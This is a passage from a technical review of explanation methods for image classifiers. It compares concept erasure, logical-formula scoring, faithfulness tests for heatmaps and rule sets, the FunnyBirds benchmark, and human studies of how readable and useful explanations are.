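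The program takes the activations just before the final layer and converts them into CLIP's format with a learned linear map. CLIP's text encoder supplies a direction for each concept from captions such as "a photo of a wheel". After erasing concepts, the program uses a second linear map to convert the activations back and runs the final layer on them. The researchers compared three ways to erase a concept:

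- Ortho, their own method, makes the smallest change that sets the concept's score to zero and leaves the scores of all other concepts as they were.
- SPLiCE rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones.
- LEACE uses example pictures to find a small change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1), the direction for "wheel" is (1, 0) and the direction for "road" is (0.6, 0.8). Both concepts have a score of 2. To erase "wheel" and keep "road" at 2, Ortho must change the activations to (0, 2.5). The second number more than doubles, although the aim was only to remove "wheel". The result may be unlike anything the final layer received in training, which is also the problem with covering part of a photograph with a grey patch.

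The researchers tested CLIP itself as a classifier, two ResNet-18 networks and two VGG19 networks. The pictures were photographs of animals and vehicles from a collection called RIVAL10 and satellite images from one called EuroSAT, and the vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts. Each explanation covered a group of up to 700 pictures, such as all correctly labelled cars. For cars on a ResNet-18, "taxi" alone was a sufficient reason in 86 per cent of pictures with Ortho. The most common contrastive reason for the same group changed completely with the erasing method:

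| Erasing method | Most common contrastive reason | Share of car pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | drive, flight, animal, wild, hunter, farm | 19% |
| SPLiCE | civic | 47% |
| LEACE | wheel, barrier | 89% |

Some of these concepts, such as "flight" and "barrier", had negative scores, meaning the activations pointed away from them. A picture could have more than a thousand reasons, but in most groups ten or fewer reasons were enough to cover every picture.

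With Ortho or SPLiCE, a search that uses the link between sufficient and contrastive reasons took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 pictures, or under a second each. Trying every set of one or two concepts took 1.5 to 2 hours. With LEACE, the faster search often exceeded the ten-hour limit, because LEACE needs a new calculation for each set of concepts.

The researchers' program is fast because it tests only one combination of erased concepts. Proving that 10 concepts out of 300 are sufficient would require testing all 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the other 290, but the program tests only the one with all 290 erased. That is enough if restoring concepts never changes the label. When the researchers restored up to ten random concepts one at a time, the label stayed the same in 53 to 99 per cent of checks, depending on the group. So these "sufficient" reasons guarantee the label when all the other concepts are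 erased, but not when some of them are present.

A contrastive reason is more secure, because the program has actually erased the concepts and the label has changed. But the faster search used by Canizales and colleagues can return a reason that isn't minimal, so their claim that the shortcut can't make contrastive reasons incorrect isn't quite true of that search. It shortens a set by dropping one concept at a time. If erasing three concepts changes the label and erasing any two of them doesn't, the search stops at three, even if erasing a single one would also have worked.

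Both kinds of reason assume that the concept directions are right and that the linear maps preserve them. This is doubtful for VGG19. In one check, converting the activations to CLIP's format and back raised a separate score for "wings" from 0.003 to 0.33 before the program had erased anything. Erasing "wings" then lowered the score only to 0.19.

To judge plausibility, Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, classify each concept as relevant or irrelevant to the group of pictures. An explanation counted as fully plausible if all its positive concepts were relevant and all its negative ones irrelevant. More explanations were plausible than implausible, but a considerable share were only partly plausible. CLIP generally did best and VGG19 worst. The researchers chart the shares without giving percentages, and no humans rated the explanations.

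A low rating can have different causes. One of the most common explanations for ships on CLIP combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". The network may depend on something odd, or the direction for "sausage" may represent something other than sausages. The researchers suggest that VGG19's low plausibility may come from the linear maps rather than the network.

### Scoring logical formulas

A sufficient reason either fixes the label or doesn't. Symbolic XAI, which Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, instead scores how much a logical formula contributes to the output. One version of the method hides parts of the picture, as SHAP does. For two parts A and B, the scores are then

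score(A and not B) = f(B hidden) − f(A and B hidden)

score(A and B) = f(nothing hidden) − f(A hidden) − f(B hidden) + f(A and B hidden)

where f is the class score. The score for "A and not B" is therefore what A adds when B is hidden. For a picture with a spout and a handle, these are the scores for two teapot classifiers, each of which outputs 1 for "teapot" and 0 otherwise:

| Formula | Either part is enough | Both parts are necessary |
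|---|---|---|
| spout and not handle | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| handle and not spout | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| spout and handle | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |

The scores distinguish the two classifiers. The −1 corrects for counting the same evidence twice, since the second part adds nothing once the first is there. It doesn't mean that having both parts counts against "teapot". In each column, the three scores add up to the difference between the output for the full picture and the output with both parts hidden.

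This sum is correct for any classifier, but it doesn't guarantee that the label would stay the same in other pictures. The number of combinations also doubles with every added part, so 20 parts give more than a million. Schnake and colleagues therefore search for the formulas that best summarise the network's behaviour.

A formula's meaning still depends on the replacement value and on the names of the parts. "Not handle" means that a replacement, such as a grey patch, covers the pixels someone has identified as the handle. If the classifier responds to that patch as it would to a lid, the score for "spout and not handle" includes the effect of a lid that isn't in the picture.

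## Comparing the faithfulness of heatmaps and rules

Researchers usually test a heatmap by removing pixels from the image, and a rule set by its agreement fidelity, which is how often its labels match the classifier's. Suppose a heatmap has a deletion area of 0.12, and a rule set for the same classifier has an agreement fidelity of 0.99. These numbers don't show which explanation is more faithful, because deletion area is computed from the probability of one class on edited images, and agreement fidelity from labels on unedited images.

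The two scales also have different limits. A long enough rule set can reach an agreement of 1 if its facts distinguish the pictures. The lowest possible deletion area depends on the classifier, so an area of 0.12 may be nearly perfect for one classifier and mediocre for another. If any one of several parts of a picture is enough to produce the label, even the best ranking of pixels gets a large area.

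A deletion test measures which evidence affects the output, but its result depends on the replacement value, and it ignores how parts combine. Poolpol and colleagues add that the result can depend on whether the tester tracks the probability of the predicted class or the correct class. These classes differ whenever the classifier is wrong, and an explanation of its output should be tested on the class it predicted. Agreement fidelity needs no replacement value because the test doesn't edit the images, but for the same reason it can't show what evidence the classifier used.

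### How much agreement comes from accuracy alone

Suppose the classifier is right on a share a of the pictures and the rules are right on a share r. The classifier is then wrong on 1 − a and the rules on 1 − r. Even if they are never wrong on the same picture, the pictures with at least one error make up no more than (1 − a) + (1 − r). On all the others, both give the correct label and so agree:

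agreement fidelity ≥ 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − r) = a + r − 1

If the rules and the network each classify 99 per cent of the pictures correctly, they agree on at least 98 per cent, even if someone wrote the rules from a textbook and never saw the network.

A list of the correct labels would agree with the network even more often, on exactly the share a of images that the network classifies correctly. If the network is 99 per cent accurate, a rule set therefore has to agree with it on more than 99 per cent of images to match it better than the list does. For the correct and scrambled faces, for example, the list would have scored about as well as the extracted rules.

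Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes a score that makes this kind of comparison explicit:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the classifier) / (reference's disagreement with the classifier)

A skill of 1 means perfect imitation, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference. Burger uses a constant prediction as the reference, but the true labels are stricter. With the true labels as the reference and a network that is 99 per cent accurate, an agreement of 0.98 gives a skill of 1 − 0.02 / 0.01 = −1, and an agreement of 0.998 gives 0.8.

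The lower bound on agreement matters less when accuracy is low. On ten indoor scenes, NeSyFOLD's network was right on 70 per cent of pictures and its rules on 42 per cent, which guaranteed agreement on only 12 per cent. If their errors were independent and their wrong labels random, they would agree on about 31 per cent. They actually agreed on 46 per cent, which suggests that the rules share something with the network, although the same pictures may just be easy for both. The correct labels would still match the network's output more often than the rules did, on 70 per cent of pictures.

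### Mistakes and unusual pictures

Scoring agreement only on the pictures the classifier gets wrong removes most of the agreement that arises because both the classifier and the rules are accurate. Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 1,000 pictures. One rule set mislabels 10 different pictures, and another makes 8 of the network's mistakes and no others. Their agreement fidelities are similar, at 0.98 and 0.998, but the first rule set reproduces none of the network's mistakes and the second reproduces 80 per cent of them.

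A mistake shared by the rules and the network is better evidence that the rules are faithful when there are many classes, because the rules must give the same wrong label as the network. With two classes, both only have to be wrong on the same picture, which may happen because the picture is blurred. An accurate network makes few mistakes on an ordinary test set, so testers may need to collect difficult pictures.

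Agreement also depends on where the tester measures it. Burger trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane and picked 50 places near the boundary between them. For each place, Burger trained a simple surrogate on 3,000 random points around it and tested it on another 4,500. The average skill was 0.742 over all test points but only 0.258 within 0.3 of the place being explained. Only about 4 per cent of the test points are that close, so their low scores hardly affect the overall average.

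Rabold addresses the same problem when learning rules about single pictures. Each example has a weight of 1 / (1 + d)², where d is its distance from the picture, so an example at distance 1 counts a quarter as much as an identical one. This favours rules that agree with the classifier on similar pictures, but testers still need to report that agreement separately.

Test cases can be unusual, but they should be possible. When Burger added random noise to five columns of census data, 72.86 per cent of the resulting rows broke physical limits, for example with a negative capital gain. When the noise preserved the correlations between the columns, the share was 73.20 per cent. Agreement on such rows is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real people, just as agreement on pictures with grey holes is weak evidence of how it treats ordinary photographs.

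The few cases where a surrogate and a network disagree can also be the important ones. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict numbers instead of labels. Some surrogates matched these networks closely but missed what made the networks better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on that data.

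### One rule set for two classifiers

Even perfect agreement, mistakes included, doesn't establish what a classifier relies on. Suppose classifier A labels a picture "teapot" if it detects a spout, and classifier B does so if it detects a handle. The rule set is "teapot if there is a spout, otherwise vase". The test set has ten pictures, and the last two rows of the table show edits that someone makes afterwards:

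| Pictures | Classifier A | Classifier B | Rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: teapots with a spout and a handle | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| 6 to 9: plain vases | vase | vase | vase |
| 10: vase with a handle and a spout-like lip | teapot | teapot | teapot |
| 1 to 5 with the spout removed | vase | teapot | vase |
| 1 to 5 with the handle removed | teapot | vase | teapot |

The rule set agrees with both classifiers on all ten test pictures, including the one they get wrong. An alternative rule set, "teapot if there is a handle", would do equally well. After the edits, the first rule set always agrees with A and never with B. An unusual picture, such as a vase with a handle and no spout, would also distinguish the two classifiers.

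An occlusion heatmap would highlight the spout for A and the handle for B, because the method runs the classifier on edited pictures. The rule set failed to separate A from B only because nobody had tested it on such pictures. High agreement can hide this problem in practice. With CoReX, for example, the network still recognised teapots without any of the filters in the teapot rules.

Agreement after edits can be misleading too if most edits don't change the classifier's label. If only 5 of 100 edits change it, a rule set whose label never changes still agrees with the classifier on the other 95. A better measure is agreement on only the edits that change the classifier's label, the rules' label or both.

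*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can agree perfectly with a classifier and still mislead people about it when the features in the explanation are correlated with the ones the classifier uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then searched for rules that imitated it without mentioning either. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw these rules instead of the classifier itself.

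The same ambiguity can arise when no one intends to mislead. In another of Burger's experiments, with 250 rows of census data, changing how a program sampled the data altered the surrogates' coefficients. The surrogates' agreement with the classifier did not change as much, so it gave little reason to prefer one set of coefficients over another.

### Similar predictions, different heatmaps

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, looked for this ambiguity in heatmaps from networks that predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used 1,367 images that 25 people had rated, and six pretrained networks that they left unchanged. They trained a small network on top of each one ten times, with different random starting values and different divisions of the data.

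The predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 to 0.63 with the human ratings. Because the ratings were noisy, the researchers estimated that even a perfect model would reach only about 0.82. The two best networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, reached 0.62 and 0.63.

Heatmaps were fairly stable when the researchers retrained the added part of the same network. Average correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 for Grad-CAM, depending on the network, and from 0.76 to 0.88 for LIME. Between different networks, Grad-CAM maps agreed weakly to moderately, and LIME maps agreed little. A third method, which covers square patches of three sizes, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19.

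Heatmaps that differ between networks aren't necessarily wrong, because the networks may rely on different evidence. Independent evidence suggests that the VGG networks learned to predict authenticity from image quality. People tended to rate high-quality images as authentic, and after the researchers controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03). For the other four networks, the correlation was still 0.15 to 0.24.

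The near-zero result for covered patches is weaker evidence. The researchers didn't measure how stable these maps were within one network, because that would have taken too long, so noise may explain part of the disagreement. They also didn't test whether any of the heatmaps were faithful. Two networks that predict the ratings equally well can also differ on individual images, whereas the two teapot classifiers gave identical labels. The study does show that good predictions are not enough to determine which parts of an image matter to people, which was the researchers' main concern.

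### Scoring explanations by bird parts

To compare different types of explanation, researchers need to convert them into a common form. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses pixels for this, running insertion and deletion tests on both heatmaps and a causal method called ReX. On ImageNet, ReX had an insertion area of 0.687, compared with 0.726 for LIME, 0.600 for RISE and 0.294 for Grad-CAM.

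Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, remove parts of objects instead. They designed 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. A program can render the same bird without its beak, for example, and leave no hole in the picture. In half of the training pictures, they removed a random number of parts, from none to all five, so that the networks would be familiar with birds that lack parts. This avoids the main objection to deletion tests, but it requires networks trained for the purpose on simple pictures.

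Hesse and colleagues convert every explanation into a score for each part or a list of important parts. For a heatmap, the part's score is the sum of the pixel scores inside it. They then measure three things:

- Completeness is high if the listed parts are enough to keep the label, removing them changes it, and the list leaves out parts that the network ignores.
- Correctness measures whether the parts with the highest scores are the ones whose removal lowers the class score most.
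- Contrastivity measures whether explanations for two different species highlight the parts that belong to each.

The formula for correctness is

correctness = ½ + ½ × average rank correlation

Suppose a heatmap ranks the parts in the order beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, but removing them one at a time gives the order wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. The rank correlation is 0.8, so correctness is 0.9. If the two orders are unrelated, correctness is 0.5.

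The study covers 24 combinations of network and explanation method. These are some of the results:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
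| ResNet-50 | RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Vision transformer | RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

Each of the three methods has the highest correctness on a different network, so a ranking from one network doesn't hold for another. Correctness is low overall. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.1, and even the best score, 0.79, corresponds to 0.58. The heatmaps were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them.

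The problem may lie partly in the test. Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, which assumes that each part contributes separately. If a network can identify a species from several different pairs of parts, removing any single part may barely change its output, and ranking the five parts by such tiny effects is not very informative.

### What the conversion adds

How researchers convert an explanation can matter as much as the explanation itself. Hesse and colleagues treat a LIME map as a yes-or-no selection of regions, so LIME gets no correctness score, even though it produces a coefficient for each region.

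The results for ProtoPNet changed much more. This network classifies a picture by comparing its patches with stored patches from training pictures. Hesse and colleagues converted its explanations by drawing boxes around the matching patches, and reported a correctness of 0.24, the lowest in the study. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code, and correcting it raised the score to 0.75. Replacing the boxes with the more precise similarity maps they are drawn from raised it to 0.83, higher than any score in the original study. But with the maps, keeping only the parts marked as important preserved the label in 84 per cent of cases, down from 91 per cent.

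Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test ConEx, a heatmap built from named concepts. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.78 for completeness, 0.64 for correctness and 0.92 for contrastivity, beating iterated integrated attributions by 0.04 or 0.05 on each. However, they gave ConEx the benchmark's own five parts as its concepts, which probably helped. They also reported a contrastivity score of 0.68 for Grad-CAM, while Hesse and colleagues had reported 0.78 for what should be the same network, so differences in implementation can be larger than ConEx's lead.

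*OMENN* (2024) and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) also use FunnyBirds to test attribution methods. No published study appears to score heatmaps and extracted rules on the same image classifier with the same intervention. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation practices vary widely even within research on symbolic explanation.

FunnyBirds could provide such a test if both kinds of explanation had to predict which part removals change the network's label. A program could get a prediction from a rule set by deleting the part from the list of facts and applying the rules again. To get one from a heatmap, the program would need a threshold above which a part counts as necessary, and the ProtoPNet results suggest that the choice of threshold could determine which kind of explanation does better.

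The program would also have to remove parts in combination to confirm that a network needs at least one of two parts, a condition that a rule can express but a heatmap can't. To check relational rules, it would have to move parts too, as LIME-Aleph does.

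## How readability is measured and what tests on people found

Programs can run most tests of faithfulness, but readability depends on what a person understands from an explanation. Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so many papers instead report the explanation's size, on the assumption that a smaller one is easier to read.

### Size and sparsity

For a rule set, the usual measures are the number of rules, the total number of conditions and the number of different concepts. The first two can differ even between rule sets that always give the same labels:

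- teapot if there is a spout and a handle; teapot if there is a spout and a lid; otherwise vase
- teapot if there is a spout and also a handle or a lid; otherwise vase

The longer version has three rules and four conditions, and the shorter one has two rules and three conditions. Both use three concepts.

A heatmap is sparse if a few pixels have most of the total score. One measure of this is entropy:

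H = −Σᵢ pᵢ × ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is pixel i's share of the total score, ignoring plus and minus signs. With four regions, H ranges from 0, when one region has the whole score, to ln 4 (about 1.39), when all four have equal shares. Entropy ignores where the pixels are, so 100 scattered pixels get the same value as 100 pixels in a single block, although the block is much easier to take in. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the heatmap's file size after JPEG compression, which is smaller for simple shapes than for scattered specks.

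None of these measures takes account of names, so a one-condition rule about an unnamed filter counts as highly readable.

### Reading time for rule sets

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Their participants read rule sets that recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so that nobody could answer from experience. According to a longer report by the same team, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), every question listed three facts about an alien, and participants needed all three to find the answer. There were three tasks:

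- Simulation: choose a meal or medicine that the rules recommend for this alien.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation fits the rules.
- Counterfactual: decide whether that answer would change if one of the facts changed.

The rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each line's conclusion. Other experiments varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules and how many intermediate concepts the rules used. For example, a rule set could define "infection" as "fever and a sore throat" and then use "infection" in later lines.

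Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Almost all the others had failed the practice questions. Some were probably rushing to get paid, but the researchers also think the rule sets were hard for people without training.

These are the estimated effects on the time that participants took to reach a correct answer:

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
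| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each conclusion | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts spelled out inside the rules instead of defined separately | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

An extra concept slowed readers about as much as five or six extra lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect. The effect of length is less certain than the table suggests, because after correction for the large number of tests it was significant in only one of the two settings. The article's text says this was the recipe setting, but its p-values show that it was the medicine setting.

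Longer rule sets did not clearly lead to more mistakes. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so the added difficulty probably mostly slowed them down. Counterfactual questions were harder than simulation questions. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer, and people got more of them wrong. This is a drawback for rules, because people want them partly to find out what would change a label.

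People were faster when each rule spelled out the whole combination than when parts of it were defined separately. Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to help, because they keep the rules short. NeSyFOLD defines its exceptions separately, so "bathroom if there is a washbasin and no bed" may be quicker to read than the same rule with a numbered exception on another line, although Lage and colleagues did not test exceptions.

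These results apply to short rule sets, because no participant read more than ten lines plus a few definitions. Some of NeSyFOLD's rule sets have more than a hundred conditions. Participants also received the facts in words, whereas someone who applies a rule to a photograph first has to decide whether the photograph shows, for example, a washbasin, and whether the network's "washbasin" filter would respond to it.

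### Preference, naming and prediction

Reading time measures how quickly people can follow an explanation, but not what they learn about the classifier. Researchers have tried to measure this learning in several ways. In a preference test, people rate or rank explanations. In a naming test, they say which features they think the classifier uses. In a simulatability test, they predict the classifier's output for new pictures.

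Different measures of readability can give different results. People can like an explanation without learning anything from it. They can also learn from a heatmap that a teapot's spout matters to the classifier, yet be unable to predict whether it will recognise a teapot with a broken spout.

Simulatability is the most demanding of these tests, but it is easy to measure badly. As with agreement fidelity, a participant who always gives the true label scores well if the classifier is accurate. Researchers therefore need a comparison group without explanations and enough pictures that the classifier gets wrong. They also have to hide the explanation of the new picture. Otherwise, a method could get a perfect score by colouring the picture red whenever the classifier answers "teapot" and blue whenever it answers "vase".

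Participants in the alien experiments only had to work out what the rules recommended. A person can do that correctly and still fail to predict the classifier's output. For example, a reader who applied NeSyFOLD's rules for ten indoor scenes without a mistake would predict the network's label less than half the time.

### Predicting a network's output from heatmaps

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested 64 people with a technical background. The study used a VGG16 network that detects 20 kinds of object. Participants looked at 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven.

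For each new photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's results. In six the network had correctly detected the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had detected an animal that wasn't there. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw one for the new photograph.

Participants with heatmaps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one photograph out of 14. The network had detected the animal, rightly or wrongly, in ten of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 per cent. Showing people the network's numerical scores did not significantly improve their predictions, and neither the scores nor the heatmaps made them more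 confident.

The network's mistakes were the hardest to predict. Participants as a whole predicted its output correctly 79.4 per cent of the time when it had correctly detected the animal, 46.9 per cent when it had detected one that wasn't there and 36.7 per cent when it had missed one. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the mistakes, 49.2 per cent for false detections and 43.8 per cent for misses. These higher figures fit the other results if they cover only the group with heatmaps. In that case, the group without heatmaps would have correctly predicted only about 30 per cent of the misses, and most of the benefit of heatmaps would have come from those pictures. However, Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about different kinds of output.

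In a naming test, the same participants listed features they thought the network responded to. With heatmaps, 83.9 per cent of the features they listed were things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Without heatmaps, the figure was 54.6 per cent, and people more often mentioned general properties such as background and colour.

Heatmaps therefore affected people's beliefs about the network much more than their ability to predict its output. The researchers did not check whether the network used the listed features. They suggest that heatmaps may distract people from properties such as contrast, which can affect the output but have no specific location in the picture.

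Colin and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 1,150 people in total. Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's labels, predicted its labels for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and then repeated this twice with other photographs. Some saw heatmaps from one of six methods while studying, and others saw none. Another group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of a photograph without using the classifier, to check whether any kind of map makes people pay more attention.

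There were three tasks:

- huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background, such as snow or grass
- leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape
- kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 that often confuses them.

The researchers chose the photographs of huskies and wolves, and those of foxes, so that the classifier was wrong on half of each set. Being able to tell the animals apart therefore did not help people predict its labels.

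The researchers measured usefulness as

utility = share of correct predictions with heatmaps ÷ share of correct predictions without heatmaps

A value of 1 means that the heatmaps made no difference. These are the results over all three rounds:

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
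| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last round of the husky and wolf task, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84 per cent of the labels, compared with 63 per cent for those who had seen none. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave statistically significant gains on this task. The gains were smaller for leaves, where only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no heatmap. No method helped with foxes.

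These differences make sense because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Someone who sees that the highlighted area is always behind the animal can guess that the background matters and check it in the next photograph. But learning that a classifier relies on a fox's ears doesn't help much, because both kinds of fox have ears and the heatmap doesn't show which ear shape points to which label.

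*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps made by Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation. The 166 participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw heatmaps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, they saw three photographs of one ImageNet class with heatmaps for a ResNet-50 network. They then estimated how often the network classifies photographs of that class correctly, and predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

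The Grad-CAM group's estimates of accuracy were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. Participants made wrong predictions for 37, 39 and 40 per cent of the photographs respectively. Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME on both tasks, but better than guided backpropagation only at estimating accuracy. Every group saw heatmaps, so the study can't show whether any of the three methods was better than having no heatmap. After the instructions and practice rounds, 96 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, but their error rates suggest they were overconfident.

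### Which scores go with usefulness

Colin and colleagues looked for a mathematical score that could predict which of their six methods help people, since such a score would save researchers from testing each method on hundreds of participants. They found little relation between utility and the deletion test, and any relation may have been negative. For huskies and wolves, and for leaves, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

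This doesn't mean that faithfulness is bad for users. Deletion scores measure faithfulness poorly because they depend on the replacement value, and six methods on three tasks give few data points. A faithful heatmap can also be too complicated to learn from. For huskies and wolves, heatmaps with smaller JPEG files were clearly more useful, but there was no clear relation for leaves, and file size couldn't explain why every method failed on foxes.

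Heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, and this similarity was the best predictor of their usefulness. The researchers measured it with LPIPS, a score based on neural-network features that roughly matches human judgments of similarity. For foxes, the similarity was high with every method. The link between similarity and usefulness supports the idea that people need to know what the classifier has detected as well as where. But the three tasks also differed in other ways, such as which network made the predictions, so similarity may not be the only reason.

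Kares and colleagues computed seven scores for their heatmaps. These are four of them, along with the results from users:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Sparseness | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Users' error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
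| Users' wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |

The researchers counted guided backpropagation as best on four of the seven scores, including deletion, although Grad-CAM helped users more. Guided backpropagation's scores are striking because its heatmaps barely change when someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers.

Kares and colleagues may have interpreted sparseness scores backwards. They treat a low score as a sign of a concise heatmap, but the software they used, Quantus, appears to compute sparseness as a Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels share the total score. Their interpretation makes Grad-CAM the most concise method by sparseness and the least concise by entropy, the other measure of conciseness. If Quantus does use a Gini index, guided backpropagation produces the most concise heatmaps by both measures, and it did best on five scores instead of four.

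This would also change another of the paper's conclusions. The researchers tested whether users made better estimates for classes whose heatmaps had better scores, and they call many of the results counterintuitive. One is that higher sparseness went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME. With a Gini index, that simply means users made better estimates when the heatmaps were more concise. Entropy gives the same result for guided backpropagation. For Grad-CAM, however, users did better when the heatmap was more spread out.

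These links rest on only 12 classes, and a class can be easy to judge for reasons unrelated to its heatmaps. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes, so it probably overstates how certain the links are. Sparsity may still be a reasonable guide for comparing heatmaps from the same method, but there is no good evidence that the method with the sparsest heatmaps is the most readable.

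### Ratings of heatmaps, concepts and rules

Preference tests are easier to run because they need no new pictures or predictions, but their results may not match how much an explanation helps. In the study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped people most, yet the three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the heatmaps or their trust in them.

Researchers can also use ratings to compare different kinds of explanation. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) used them in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* for PASTA, a collection covering 15 heatmap methods and six methods that list named concepts with their importance. They applied these methods to several classifiers and 100 photographs of indoor scenes, animals, vehicles and monuments.

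Fifteen trained annotators in India first wrote down what made them recognise the object in a photograph and drew boxes around the relevant parts. They then rated an explanation from one to five stars on questions such as whether it matched how they would explain the label themselves, whether they could trust it and whether it was easy to understand. They rated 2,200 explanations in total.

In PASTA, heatmaps generally got higher ratings than lists of concepts, and LIME and SHAP were among the highest rated methods. But the concept methods explained classifiers built around named concepts, while most of the heatmaps explained ordinary networks, so the annotators may have been reacting partly to the classifiers and not only to the format of the explanations. PASTA also contains no relational rules. The researchers report five ratings for each explanation, but they also state that each annotator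 rated 147 explanations, which would be enough for only about one rating per explanation. It is therefore unclear how far the ratings reflect more than one person's opinion.

Kazmierczak and colleagues ask annotators whether an explanation matches their own reasoning and call this "fidelity", but the question measures plausibility. A heatmap that faithfully showed a classifier relying on a copyright tag would therefore get a low rating.

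The ratings of the heatmaps were almost uncorrelated with the results of faithfulness tests. In these tests, the researchers replaced pixels in four ways, including the method from ROAD. The correlations between the test results and the ratings on six questions ranged from −0.13 to 0.08.

In a much smaller study, Finzel and colleagues asked four bird experts to rank explanations from CoReX, which learns relational rules about a network's filters. The network distinguished two pairs of sparrow species (Brewer's and vesper sparrows from fox and song sparrows) and two pairs of blackbird species. The experts compared four kinds of explanation:

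- a heatmap
- a rule translated into a sentence
- the heatmap and the rule together
- an official description of the species.

They ranked these by usefulness for telling the birds apart. The heatmap and rule together scored higher than either alone, and so did the official descriptions. The researchers show these results only in a chart.

How much the ranking means depends on whether the experts agreed with each other. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

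α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

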